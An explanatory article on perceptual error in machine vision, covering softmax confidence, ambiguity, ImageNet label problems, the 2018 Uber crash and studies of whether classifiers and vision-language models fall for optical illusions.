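# Perceptual error in AI vision: ambiguity, illusion, adversarial examples and machine self-doubt

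## How a machine sees and what it means for it to be wrong

Computer vision is the branch of artificial intelligence that extracts information about the world from images and other sensor readings. Hospitals use it to sort scans, and robotaxi companies use it to steer cars. The output is always a claim about a scene, such as that a pedestrian is ahead or that the wall is three metres away. Such a claim, called a *percept*, may be a label, a box around an object, a distance or a whole sentence. A percept is wrong when it does not match the scene.

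Some perceptual errors come from a noisy reading and disappear in the next frame. Others are systematic, meaning that the same kind of scene produces the same mistake every time. Taking more pictures does not correct a systematic error, and someone who knows about it can cause it on purpose.

### From light to label

When the forward camera of a self-driving car captures a frame, light passes through the lens onto a sensor, which turns it into electrical signals, and a converter turns the signals into numbers. *ILLRAW* (2026), a paper on detecting objects in unprocessed camera data, calls the result a RAW image. Information can be lost even at this stage, because strong sunlight pushes parts of the sensor to their maximum value and darkness leaves little but noise.

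Each point on a typical sensor records only one colour, so a RAW image is not yet a colour picture. To make one that looks good to people, an image signal processor estimates the missing colours from neighbouring points (demosaicing), then adjusts the white balance, compresses the range of brightness, removes noise and sharpens edges. *FreqAdapt* (2026) warns that running these steps in sequence can accumulate errors and lose information that a vision model needs. *Raw or Cooked?* (2023) adds that the processor inserts image data based on built-in assumptions, so a network may respond to something that was not in the scene.

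The advantage of using unprocessed sensor data instead of finished pictures seems to depend on the light. In *Soft Prototyping Camera Designs for Car Detection* (2019), networks trained on each found cars about equally well in daytime. *Raw or Cooked?* reports that a detector for RAW images found objects in poor light that the ordinary detector missed.

The frame now enters a neural network, a long series of arithmetic operations whose adjustable numbers, called weights, come from training on example images. *Illusions in Humans and AI* (Yang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes the two main designs. A convolutional network works mostly on small neighbourhoods of pixels and combines them into larger features layer by layer. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and relates every patch to every other from the start, which gives it a wider view but usually requires more training data.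 Either design can learn patterns unrelated to the object, so an irrelevant texture or a quirk of the training set can mislead it.

A *classifier*, a model that assigns an input to one of a fixed list of classes, ends with one score for each class. The scores may be any numbers at all. The softmax function turns them into positive numbers that add up to 1:

p(class i) = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z_K))

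Here zᵢ is the score of class i and K is the number of classes. Suppose the scores are 4 for "pedestrian", 2 for "cyclist" and 1 for "lamp post". The exponentials are 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, so the probabilities are 84.4%, 11.4% and 4.2%.

The arithmetic gives these figures the form of probabilities but does not make them trustworthy. Adding 100 to every score leaves the figures unchanged, because they depend only on the differences between scores. Doubling every score raises "pedestrian" to 98% without changing the order of the classes. The figures must also add up to 1 over the listed classes, so even a kangaroo in the road gets a full set of probabilities for pedestrian, cyclist and lamp post. *Calibration* is how closely stated confidence matches the actual frequency of being right, for example whether answers given at 84% are right 84% of the time.

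Software then usually reports the class with the highest probability, perhaps only if it passes some threshold. A 51% probability and a 99% probability can therefore both be reported as "pedestrian", and the rest of the machine acts on that label.

A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 shows that a car's system can detect a person without recognising her as one. An Uber test car struck a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road at night. According to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, the system first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact and recorded no sensor failure. It labelled her as a vehicle, then as "other", and switched between the two several times before labelling her as a bicycle, then as "other", then as a bicycle again. It never labelled her as a pedestrian, and its design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

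Each time the label changed, the software also disregarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict where she was heading. It placed her fully in the car's path only 1.2 seconds before impact, then delayed braking for one second. Uber had built in that delay out of concern about false alarms.

A machine can perceive a scene correctly and still act wrongly. In May 2026 the robotaxi company Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles whose software recognised flooded roads and slowed down but could still drive into the water, according to IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?* The next month it recalled nearly 3,900 because cars had failed to recognise signs closing freeway ramps and driven past them, according to Geo News' *Google's self-driving robotaxis recalled again after software issue* (2026). Of these two faults, only the missed signs were a failure of perception.

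### Models that answer in words

A *vision-language model* takes images and text and answers in text. It converts patches of the image into lists of numbers, called visual tokens, and processes them together with the tokens of the user's question, which are words and pieces of words. It then scores every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The program picks a token, adds it to the text, and repeats the cycle until the answer is complete.

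The model still uses a softmax, but over words instead of object classes. Its answers are not limited to a fixed list, which makes it far more flexible but also means it can mention things that are not in the picture. Each new word depends on the image, the question and the words already written. The probability of a word is also not the probability that a claim is true, because the probability of a single percept may be split among "man", "pedestrian" and "someone".

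A model can give the wrong answer even when it has the right information inside it. Zou and Marttinen (2026), in *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models*, asked eleven models which of two objects was closer to the camera. In one set of computer-generated scenes, the farther object sat lower in the frame, where nearer things usually are. Guessing would give 50% accuracy, but Qwen3-VL-8B got 42.8% right and LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B only 7.4%.

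Zou and Marttinen then trained a simple linear classifier, or *probe*, on Qwen's internal representations of the two objects. On scenes of this kind, the probe identified the closer object 99.0% of the time. A probe's success doesn't prove that the model uses the information, so they strengthened the signal the probe had found, without changing the model's weights, and Qwen's accuracy rose to 71.4%. The same method helped the Gemma-4 models much less and made them slightly worse on real photographs, so the gap between what a model represents and what it answers has no single simple fix.

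### One image, many possible scenes

Vision models rely on cues such as height in the frame because an image does not fix distance. If f is the focal length of the lens, an object of height H at distance Z produces an image of height

h = f × H / Z

An adult 1.8 metres tall who is 20 metres away and a child 0.9 metres tall who is 10 metres away therefore have the same height in the picture, as does anything else with the same ratio of height H to distance Z. Vision is *underdetermined*, meaning that the image alone is compatible with more than one scene.

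Brightness has the same problem. *Lighting direction and visual field modulate perceived intensity of illumination* explains that the light reaching the eye from a surface is the illumination multiplied by the surface's reflectance. A grey card in strong light can therefore match a white card in weak light. Motion is ambiguous too, because a slow object nearby and a fast one far away can cross the image at the same speed. *Perceptual distortions and deceptions* traces the general point to the eighteenth-century philosopher George Berkeley and notes that computer vision faces similar difficulties.

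Mathematicians call a problem without a unique solution ill-posed. *The Concept of Symmetry and the Theory of Perception* holds that the only known way to make such a problem solvable is to restrict the acceptable interpretations, which means assuming something about the world. In *Information Is Where You Find It*, Warren (2021) follows the psychologist James Gibson in finding this approach circular, because if seeing requires prior knowledge of the world, it is hard to explain how any creature acquired that knowledge. Gibson argued instead that, within the environment an animal actually inhabits, richer patterns determine the properties that matter to it.

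Warren's best example is a fish that senses objects by how they distort an electric field around its body. An object casts a "shadow" on the fish's skin that is wider when the object is larger or farther away, so width alone doesn't reveal size or distance. But the ratio of the shadow's slope to its peak gives the distance of most objects, whatever their size, and the fish's behaviour follows that ratio. Perfect metal spheres, which are rare in the fish's habitat, are an exception. A sphere 3 centimetres away gives the same ratio as a cube 4.5 centimetres away, so the fish judges the sphere to be farther away than it is.

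Warren anticipates the reply that these constraints are just assumptions under another name. The dispute makes little difference to someone building a camera system, because the regularity has to hold wherever the system operates, and a robotaxi may well encounter an exception like the metal sphere.

In *What the Averages Hide*, Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) measured how well current networks use learned assumptions to estimate distances in metres from a single photograph. They tested eleven network designs on 4,406 pictures of everyday scenes, running most of them both with and without data about the lens. They counted a picture as a failure when the estimated depth was close to the truth at fewer than half of its measured points. The lowest failure rate was 7.7%. Across all the tests, 78.8% of the failures had the shape of the scene right and only its scale wrong, as one would expect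 from the geometry. They point out that a photograph of a blank wall may show a wall one metre away or five.

One comparison used pictures of a table with and without objects on it. Adding objects reduced the average error in scale for ten of the eleven models. The objects' familiar sizes may have helped, but objects also add texture and geometry, so the comparison cannot show which cue reduced the error.

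More training can improve such guesses, but it doesn't turn them into measurements. *Any to Full* (2026) calls the ambiguity of scale fundamentally unsolved unless reliable measurements are available. Lidar provides them by timing how long a laser pulse takes to return. A system with only a single image has to rely on patterns that are usually true, and these can be fairly weak. In the photographs that Zou and Marttinen examined, when one object was clearly lower in the frame than another, it was closer to the camera in 76.3% of cases.

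### Two measures of reliability

*Perceptual reliability* is how often a system's percepts are correct under stated conditions. For a pedestrian detector, that can mean either its detection rate or its precision. The *detection rate* is how often the detector fires when a frame contains a pedestrian, and *precision* is how often a frame contains a pedestrian when the detector fires. People often quote the detection rate as if it were the precision.

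Suppose one frame in 1,000 shows a pedestrian, and a detector fires in 99% of the frames that show one and 1% of the frames that do not. Of 100,000 frames, 100 show a pedestrian, and the detector fires in 99 of them. It also fires in 1% of the other 99,900, which makes 999 false alarms. So 99 of its 1,098 alarms, or about 9%, are right.

Bayes' rule, the formula for reversing a conditional probability, gives the same answer:

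P(pedestrian | alarm) = P(alarm | pedestrian) × P(pedestrian) / P(alarm)

= (0.99 × 0.001) / (0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.999) ≈ 0.09

The vertical bar means "given". On a busy street where one frame in ten shows a pedestrian, about 92% of the same detector's alarms would be right, so a test on crowded streets is a poor guide to precision on an empty road at night. But the absence of an alarm is reliable even in the original example, where only about one in 99,000 frames without an alarm contains a pedestrian.

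Waiting for a second alarm filters out fewer false alarms than it would if errors in successive frames were independent, because a poster that sets off the detector in one frame is usually still there in the next. With independent errors, two alarms in a row would be right about 91% of the time. The car also keeps moving during the wait. At 43 miles an hour, roughly the speed of the Uber car when it began its one-second delay, a car covers about 19 metres in a second.

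A detector's alarms are more likely to be false when its target is rare. In October 2025 an AI security system at a high school in Baltimore County, Maryland, flagged a student's empty crisp bag as a possible gun, and armed police handcuffed and searched him. Tsui and Sottile report in *Student handcuffed after Doritos bag mistaken for a gun* that school safety officials had quickly determined there was no weapon. One false alarm does not show how often the system errs. But if guns appear in far fewer than one frame in 1,000, most of a detector's alarms can be false even if it raises very few false alarms per frame.

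### Five kinds of error

An error rate measures how often a system is wrong but doesn't explain its errors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Perception* (2005) distinguishes veridical perception from two kinds of error. In veridical perception, an object appears as it is. In an illusion, an object appears other than it is, as when a white wall looks yellow in odd lighting. In a hallucination, the subject seems to perceive an object that isn't there. These definitions concern experiences, but they also apply to percepts without assuming that a machine has experiences. Whether a machine can distinguish appearance from reality is a separate philosophical question.

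Machine vision needs further categories for images that leave the matter open and for deliberate interference.

| Kind of error | Cause | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | The input fits more than one state of the world, and the system reports one as settled | A blank wall that may be one metre away or five |
| Illusion | An assumption that usually serves well leads to a misreading of something present | A model picks the farther object as closer because it sits lower in the frame |
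| Hallucination | The system reports something to which nothing in the input corresponds | A description of an empty room mentions a dog |
| Adversarial example | Someone alters the input, usually slightly, so that a model misreads it | Added noise turns a classifier's "panda" into "gibbon" |
| Deceived sensor | Someone feeds the sensor a false signal or stages the scene before it | A strong light blinds a camera |

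Writers use these terms differently. *When Images Fool AI Models*, in Communications of the ACM, likens adversarial examples to optical illusions for machines, and Yang and colleagues count hallucinations among the illusions peculiar to AI. Sorting errors by cause is more useful to anyone fixing the system, because the output looks the same in every case. A "pedestrian" detected on an empty road may be the network's hallucination or a figure that an attacker projected onto the tarmac, and more training data would be a poor defence against the attacker.

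Some cases are still hard to classify. If the camera image of the crisp bag could have shown a gun, the school's false alarm came from an ambiguous image, and a second camera angle might have prevented it. If a careful person could have recognised the bag from the same frame, the system misread the image.

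## Ambiguity: when the image does not settle what is there

An image is *ambiguous* when no observer could tell from it alone which of the possible scenes is real. Ambiguity always depends on the question and the input. A photograph of a blank wall shows that it is a wall but not how far away it is, while a single lidar reading would give the distance.

A dark upright shape in fog could be a person or a post, and walking closer would show which. Fog lowers the quality of the image, but poor quality creates ambiguity only when it removes the details that would tell the candidates apart. A grainy picture of a giraffe, for example, leaves little doubt about the animal. Sharp images can also be ambiguous. The photograph of the wall is ambiguous even if it is perfectly sharp.

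Doubt can also come from *vagueness*, when a category has no sharp boundary. Someone who knows everything about a body of water may still not know whether to call it a pond or a lake. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (*Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, 2026) met a similar problem when they relabelled a large collection of test photographs. Their annotators kept asking whether a toy gun is a toy or a gun, and whether a face in a mirror is a face. A clearer photograph would not have answered either question, so the team added tags for imitations and reflections.

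Ambiguity is harder to separate from the observer's own ignorance. Volkov and colleagues changed the label on one of the photographs from "Saharan horned viper" to "sidewinder", a snake that looks nearly identical to non-experts. They confirmed the change by tracing the picture to a wildlife biologist in Utah. If a snake specialist could have identified the species from the picture, the annotators only lacked knowledge; otherwise, the picture was ambiguous. Researchers call uncertainty that comes from the input *aleatoric* and uncertainty that comes from gaps in learning *epistemic*, but it can be hard to know which one is present, as with this snake.

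The duck-rabbit, a drawing that the psychologist Joseph Jastrow published in 1899, fits the definition less neatly than the shape in fog. The same lines can be seen as a duck's beak or a rabbit's ears. There is no real animal to identify, so a closer look would reveal nothing more. A system that answers "duck" has given one of two acceptable readings and left out the other, whereas the same kind of answer about the shape in fog could be false.

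Anyone can see the monitor, keyboard and mouse in a clear photograph of a desk, so the image isn't ambiguous. Problems arise when a test accepts only one label for the whole picture.

### Photographs with more than one right label

ImageNet, for years the standard test of image classifiers, gives each of the 50,000 photographs in its validation set one official label from a list of 1,000 classes. Its makers searched the internet for pictures of each class, then asked people whether that class was present. A picture found by searching for "monitor" could therefore keep that label even if it showed a whole desk.

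Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, checked the labels by having six classifiers propose alternatives. When all six agreed with the official label, the researchers kept it. The remaining 24,889 photographs went to human raters. Each task showed five raters a photograph with up to eight candidate labels side by side. For each label, the raters answered "yes" if they were 95% sure that the object was there, "no" if they were 95% sure that it wasn't, and "maybe" otherwise. A statistical model then estimated how error-prone each rater was and combined the answers.

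The re-annotation produced 57,553 labels for 46,837 photographs. The team discarded the other 3,163, which ended up with no label. About 29% of the re-annotated pictures showed several objects or belonged to a category that ImageNet lists under two names, such as "laptop" and "notebook". The duplicate names are a flaw in the list rather than a case of ambiguity or vagueness.

Pictures in the "desktop computer" class usually also show a monitor and a keyboard, so more than one label is correct. A model that picked at random among the correct labels would match the official one 29.9% of the time, yet two of the best classifiers matched it 71.1% of the time. Beyer and colleagues concluded that the classifiers had picked up the biases of the labelling procedure. Part of the classifiers' score therefore measured how well they predicted which correct label the makers of the test had chosen.

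Training a network on several labels per image can improve its accuracy. *Re-labeling ImageNet* (2021) did this, with each label tied to a place in the picture, and raised accuracy on the original test by 1.4 percentage points to 78.9%.

Volkov and colleagues rechecked the entire validation set with seven trained annotators, who could consult suggestions from models. They judged about 12% of the original labels to be wrong. A third of the photographs had more than one valid label, and 3.8% contained nothing from the list. The share with several valid labels depends partly on the instructions given to annotators. Volkov and colleagues' figure is more than double the 14.9% they give for Beyer and colleagues' labels, largely because they at first asked annotators to mark every object they could find. The labels then depended on how hard each person looked, so they switched to asking only for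 objects that stand out on first viewing.

The new labels changed some scores much more than others. GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, rose from 72.5% to 77.6%, while EVA-02, a classifier trained on ImageNet labels, barely moved from 91.3%. The new scoring is also more lenient because it counts any valid label as correct, so GPT-5.4's rise doesn't mean that the old labels understated its skill by five points.

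### Keeping the disagreement

When annotators disagree about an image, the makers of a dataset usually take a vote and record one label. Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) kept the individual votes in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*. They asked 2,571 people to sort 200 images each from the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny images in ten categories such as cat, dog, ship and truck. The resulting dataset, CIFAR-10H, holds 511,400 judgements, or about 51 per image. A label that records the share of people who chose each category is called a *soft label*.

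To compare a model with soft labels, one can use a measure called cross-entropy:

H = −Σ p(c) × ln q(c)

Here p(c) is the share of people who chose category c, q(c) is the model's probability for it, and the sum runs over all categories. Lower scores are better. Suppose 60% of people see a cat in a blurred picture and 40% see a dog. A model that gives 99% to "cat" and 1% to "dog" scores 1.85. A model that gives 60% and 40% scores 0.67, the lowest possible score for this picture. Both models have the same ordinary accuracy on this picture because both rank "cat" first.

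Peterson and colleagues trained eight designs of convolutional network on the soft labels and, for comparison, on ordinary labels. Soft labels raised average accuracy from 83.5% to 84.5% on other pictures from CIFAR-10, and from 49.4% to 51.4% on a set of less typical examples, such as zebras in the "horse" category. Confidence changed more than accuracy did. Networks trained on soft labels were far less confident when wrong and only slightly less confident when right.

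These votes reflect more than ambiguity. Peterson and colleagues chose CIFAR-10 partly because its pictures are only 32 pixels wide, which makes people disagree more. A vote can also split because someone clicked carelessly or can't tell a frog from a toad. A split vote is a good reason to suspect that a picture is ambiguous, but researchers still have to check the cause.

### Two animals in one picture

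With bistable figures such as the duck-rabbit, researchers know in advance that there are two readings. Hu, DuTell and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Human–Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images*, used an image generator to make 300 pictures that range from mostly duck to mostly rabbit. They showed them to people, who had to choose one animal, and to eight classifiers trained on ImageNet. For each observer they fitted the curve

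P(rabbit | α) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(α − m)))

where α is the share of rabbit in the mixture, m is the mixture at which the observer says "rabbit" half the time, and β is how abruptly the answers switch. An m of 0.4 would mean that the observer is evenly split when the mixture is still 60% duck.

The classifiers leaned more towards "rabbit" than people did, and most of them switched more abruptly. Convolutional networks and vision transformers behaved similarly. The halfway mixture is only the midpoint of the generator's scale, so it can't show whether the people or the classifiers were right. Hu and colleagues leave open whether the difference comes from the classifiers' training or from quirks in the generated pictures.

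Vision-language models could in principle handle ambiguous images better than classifiers, because they can answer "a duck or a rabbit". *Evaluating Vision-Language Models on Bistable Images* (Panagopoulou, Melkin and Callison-Burch, 2024), an early test of twelve models on 29 bistable figures, found that they mostly favoured one reading. Changing the brightness or tint had little effect on most models' choices, while rotating the image had more. Rewording the question or renaming the two readings often had more effect than changing the colours. Most models kept similar preferences even when the strongest settings had reduced the picture to a single colour, so some of the preference evidently came from their language training.

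Takatsuki, Doi and colleagues (2026), in *(How) Do MLLMs Report Bistable Images Like Humans?*, asked models to list every animal in the duck-rabbit drawing. Because models may have memorised the famous drawing, they also generated 50 new pictures that look like a duck in one orientation and a rabbit after a quarter turn. They studied five models of the LLaVA family in depth and ran briefer checks on four others.

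The models almost always named only one animal for an ambiguous picture. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, answers with more than one animal received about 10% of the probability even at the angle where duck and rabbit were about equally likely. The model could list two animals, since such answers received at least 98% of the probability when a picture showed a duck and a rabbit side by side. Adding the hint "It starts with 'r'" to the question made "rabbit" more likely for the ambiguous pictures, but it had almost no effect on a picture that showed only a duck.

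Both readings were present inside the model. Some patches of the image carried evidence for a bird and others for a rabbit, and when the researchers deleted the patches for one animal, the model almost stopped naming it. They traced the model's single answer partly to how it counted objects. All five LLaVA models counted one object in the duck-rabbit, and copying in a few visual tokens from the side-by-side picture made LLaVA-1.5-7B more likely to count two and to add "and" after the first animal.

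One animal is a defensible answer, since the drawing has only one head and the question asked for the animals in the picture, not the possible ways of reading it. Some models named both animals when told that there were two. But someone making an ordinary request could not tell from the answer that the model had found evidence for a second animal. The largest model in the study has 13 billion weights, so much larger ones may behave differently.

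The two animals in the duck-rabbit face opposite ways. In *Do you see what I see?* (2025), Newen, Hinkamp and colleagues built a dataset called Ambivision around this cue. They had ChatGPT draw one animal hidden inside the body of another, such as a penguin in a horse, and got just over 200 usable pictures from roughly 30,000 prompts. For both animals in each picture, they recorded the species, a box around the body, the position of the eye and the direction of the gaze.

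They then trained several standard classifiers on the pictures and counted either animal as correct. Drawing an arrow along the gaze or marking the eye raised accuracy by over 20%. The eye mark worked best, and even a mark close to the eye was enough. Control marks in random places did worse. Giving the network the coordinates of the eye and gaze as separate numbers brought no detectable gain.

Someone who already knew where the animals were drew the marks, so the marked picture contained information that the original did not. A mark near the eye may have directed the network to the head, so the results are weak evidence that the networks had learned to follow an animal's gaze. Either animal counted as correct, so a wrong answer meant that the network had recognised neither, rather than that it had chosen the wrong one. RC Trust (2026), the research centre where Newen worked, describes the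 models' struggles as surprisingly similar to those of people, but the accuracy tests involved only networks.

The pictures also expose a weakness in software that explains a classifier's answer by highlighting the pixels that mattered. When two animals share an outline, the highlighted area can be the same for both, so it doesn't explain why the classifier chose one over the other.

### What a single label leaves out

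A classifier's lower-ranked answers contain information. Beyer and colleagues found that second and third answers were right less often than first ones but far more often than chance. A system that passes on only its top answer loses most of that information.

Suppose a car's classifier scores an object ahead as 45% "vehicle", 30% "bicycle" and 25% "pedestrian". If the rest of the software receives only the word "vehicle", it will plan for a vehicle. But if hitting a pedestrian is 1,000 times as bad as braking for nothing, and braking would prevent the collision, then braking is worthwhile whenever the chance of hitting a pedestrian is above 0.1%. The discarded 25% score is far above that threshold and could have changed the decision. A system could instead pass on all the scores or a set of plausible labels.

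A single label is also unstable when the top scores are close. If "vehicle" scores 45% and "bicycle" 44%, a one-point drop in the first and a one-point rise in the second reverse their order. The software then treats the object as a bicycle, although the evidence has hardly changed.

In the Uber test car in Tempe, a change in an object's label could change the path the system predicted for it. According to the NTSB, the system based its prediction on the object's class and earlier positions. It normally expected a vehicle, for example, to continue along its lane. When the label changed, the system no longer used the positions recorded before the change, and it treated anything labelled "other" as stationary.

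| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary; not in the car's way |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary; not in the car's way |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary; not in the car's way |
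| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary; partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; fully in its way |

At 1.5 seconds the system planned to steer right to get around the woman. By 1.2 seconds it no longer had room. The car had travelled nearly 90 metres since it first detected her.

Keeping "pedestrian" as a second possibility might not have been enough. The system assigned no destination to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, so it had to use their observed movement to predict whether they would cross. It could do this only while it kept classifying them as pedestrians. The system most needed a record of her past positions, which would have shown that something was moving towards the car's lane, even if it could not tell what.

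The scene itself may not have been ambiguous. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to see the pedestrian and react. It named the operator's distraction by her phone as the probable cause of the crash, with Uber's inadequate safety culture among the contributing factors. The labels also fit poorly, because the scene contained both a pedestrian and a bicycle, just as a photograph of a desk can show both a monitor and a keyboard. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes, so a switch from "vehicle" to "bicycle" no longer erases the evidence that the object is moving sideways.

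## Illusion: do machines misread the figures that people misread?

In the Müller-Lyer figure, two lines of equal length have a pair of short fins at each end. The fins fold inwards like arrowheads on one line and spread outwards on the other. Most people see the line with the outward fins as longer, even after measuring both. The figure isn't ambiguous, because measuring the lines shows that they are equal.

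A machine can give the same wrong answer as people for reasons unrelated to the illusion. It may be guessing, favouring the answer "top", or recognising a famous figure and repeating what textbooks say about it. Three tests help to rule these out. The error must recur when someone redraws the figure in other colours and sizes. It must follow the *inducer*, the part of the drawing that causes the illusion in people, so that swapping the fins in the Müller-Lyer figure makes the machine pick the other line. It must also disappear when the inducer is removed, so that the machine judges two equal lines without fins to be equal.

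Sinapayen and Watanabe's *Motion Illusions Generated Using Predictive Neural Networks Also Fool Humans*, an expanded version of their 2021 preprint, defines an illusion more strictly. The observer must be able to recognise the error through other senses, and the illusion must persist once the observer knows about the error. A program that receives a single image has no other sense to check it with. The nearest equivalent test is to tell the program the true answer and then ask again how the figure looks.

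### Networks with no knowledge of illusions

The first experiments used small networks that handled only images, so they could not have learned from captions or textbooks. In *Convolutional Neural Networks Deceived by Visual Illusions*, Gomez-Villa, Martín and colleagues (2018) trained convolutional networks to remove noise, remove blur or correct the colour of the lighting in photographs. They then gave the networks figures in which identical grey patches look lighter or darker to people because of what surrounds them. Each network's output was an image, so the researchers could measure the grey it gave each patch.

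The noise-removing network shifted the greys in the human direction in four of five figures. The deblurring network also matched people on four, but it shifted the greys the wrong way on the fifth, as did the colour-correcting network. People usually see a stronger effect when the pattern is finer, but a finer pattern weakened the effect in the noise-removing network. *Visual Illusions Also Deceive Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019), a follow-up by the same team, concluded that the networks' illusions may differ considerably in nature from human ones.

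Watanabe, Kitaoka and colleagues (2018), in *Illusory Motion Reproduced by Deep Neural Networks Trained for Prediction*, trained a network called PredNet to predict the next frame of a video, using about 530,000 frames from cameras that people wore on their caps at Disney World. They then showed it the rotating snakes illusion, a still pattern of coloured rings that most people see turning, 20 times in a row. The correct prediction was another copy of the same picture, but the rings in PredNet's predicted frames turned slightly, in the direction that people see. When the picture had four rings, some turned clockwise and others counter-clockwise, again as people see them. A control picture with the same shapes but a different order of colours produced almost no motion.

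The illusory motion may be a fragile effect. Kirubeswaran and Storrs (2023), in *Inconsistent illusory motion in predictive coding deep neural networks*, found that it did not appear reliably across trained copies of the network or consistently match human perception. Even when a network makes the same error as people, it may not do so through the same mechanism. Watanabe and colleagues took their result as support for *predictive coding*, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its own input. But Bach and Atala-Gérard (2020), in *The Rotating Snakes Illusion Is a Straightforward Consequence of Nonlinearity*, derived the same illusion from an array of simple motion detectors that don't make predictions.

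For a harder test of the prediction account, Sinapayen and Watanabe reversed the process and had a program evolve still images in which PredNet predicted motion. In 2025 they showed a selection to 293 people. Most people saw some motion in the black-and-white images for which PredNet had predicted rotation, but most saw none in the colour images. No generated image was nearly as effective as the rotating snakes illusion. PredNet and people therefore share some errors that nobody had designed, but PredNet also predicts motion where most people see none.

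### Figures that only look like illusions

Unlike these small networks, vision-language models are trained on data that include the famous figures and explanations of them. A model that calls the two Müller-Lyer lines equal may have compared them, or it may have learned that the lines in this figure are always equal. If it answers that one line looks longer, it may have learned that people say so.

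Ullman (2024), in *The Illusion-Illusion*, separated these possibilities with figures that resemble famous illusions but contain no trick. In one, the Müller-Lyer lines really differ greatly in length, and in another, a picture resembling the duck-rabbit is just a duck. He made look-alikes of ten figures, added simplified control images for nine of them, and showed them to eight models with questions such as which line is longer. He scored an answer as 1 if it matched what a person would say and 0 otherwise. For a real illusion, an answer scored 1 if it either reported the false appearance or explained the illusion.

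The three leading models, GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini, mostly recognised the real illusions but also treated most of the look-alikes as illusions. When Ullman began the question with "In the following visual illusion", they treated all or nearly all of the look-alikes as illusions. He suggested that the models were matching each picture to similar ones from their training. If so, their human-like answers to the real illusions are also suspect.

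The test was small, and Ullman scored the answers himself. The models also failed many of the controls, sometimes describing a very simple image as an illusion. Some of their errors on the look-alikes may therefore have come from an inability to compare simple shapes, such as two plain squares, rather than from what they remembered.

In *Do Large Vision-Language Models Distinguish between the Actual and Apparent Features*, Shinozaki, Doi and colleagues (2025) asked models, in separate multiple-choice questions, which of two shapes *is* bigger and which *appears* bigger. They also put a subset of the images to 52 people. On real illusions, GPT-4o answered both questions correctly for 75% of the images, compared with 62.5% for people. On look-alikes of the illusions it had got right, GPT-4o answered both correctly for only 14.3%. For 81%, it correctly named the shape that appeared bigger but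 got the actual sizes wrong. The typical human answer was correct for every look-alike.

Claude 3.5 made the same mistake on 94.1% of its look-alikes, but also on 88.2% of the matching controls, which had no surrounding shapes to suggest an illusion. GPT-4o made it on 38.1% of its controls. Recall of famous figures therefore plausibly explains many of GPT-4o's errors, while Claude 3.5 may have tended to call any two similar shapes equal.

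The bias also appears in later work. In *Seeing the Evidence, Missing the Answer*, Wang and Wang (2026) report that models overwhelmingly treat an illusion as real even when the image has been altered to break it. They suspect the cause is an imbalance in the illusions in the training data.

### VI-Probe: when "equal" stops being true

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, built a much larger test, VI-Probe, from 27 classic figures that concern size, colour or the direction of lines. For each original, they made versions in which the compared property really changes, at ten strengths. In the Ebbinghaus figure, for example, two equal circles look unequal because one sits among small circles and the other among large ones. The altered versions make the two central circles truly unequal. Matching controls show the same comparison without the elements that cause the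 illusion, such as the outer circles.

Every image came with two opposite questions, such as whether two circles are the same size and whether they are different sizes. A model scored only if it answered both correctly, so one that said "no" to everything got no credit. This matters especially for small models. Qwen2.5-VL-3B gave the same answer to opposite questions almost half the time.

GPT-5 was right on 91.72% of the original illusions and 4.45% of the altered ones. On the controls it fell from 96.55% to 52.24%. Sun and colleagues compared the two falls with a ratio they call the illusion multiplier:

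R = |original illusions − altered illusions| / |original controls − altered controls|

The terms are accuracies, and a tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. For GPT-5, the result is 87.27 / 44.31 = 1.97, so its accuracy fell about twice as far with the inducers present.

| Model | Original illusions | Altered illusions | Original controls | Altered controls | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
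| GPT-5 | 91.72% | 4.45% | 96.55% | 52.24% | 1.97 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.93% | 27.55% | 88.97% | 49.17% | 1.01 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.52% | 50.66% | 83.79% | 61.55% | 0.23 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 77.93% | 15.55% | 89.31% | 24.17% | 0.96 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 22.41% | 14.07% | 74.48% | 10.72% | 0.13 |

Sun and colleagues conclude that the models fail for different reasons. They attribute GPT-5's failures to memory overriding the image, partly because its accuracy on altered illusions stayed between 0 and 5% however strong the alteration was. Claude Opus 4.1's accuracy varied with the strength of the alteration, which they interpret as competition between memory and perception. They attribute the Qwen models' failures to weak visual processing, since these models also did badly on altered controls. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model than Opus, did slightly better on altered illusions than on original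 ones, which they take as a sign that it relied on the image.

R alone can't identify these causes. A model that answered "equal" to everything would score close to 100% on most originals and 0% on most altered images, with or without inducers, so its R would be about 1. Claude Opus 4.1's R is also about 1, which suggests competition but could come partly from a general tendency to answer "equal". A tendency to answer "different" would raise scores on altered figures and lower them on originals, so Haiku's scores are not clear evidence of better vision either. GPT-5's result is harder to explain this way, because the model detected about half of the changes once the inducers were removed.

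GPT-5 called unequal circles equal, the reverse of the human illusion, where people see equal circles as unequal. Many models kept giving their old answer even when the change was well above the strength at which people noticed it about 95% of the time.

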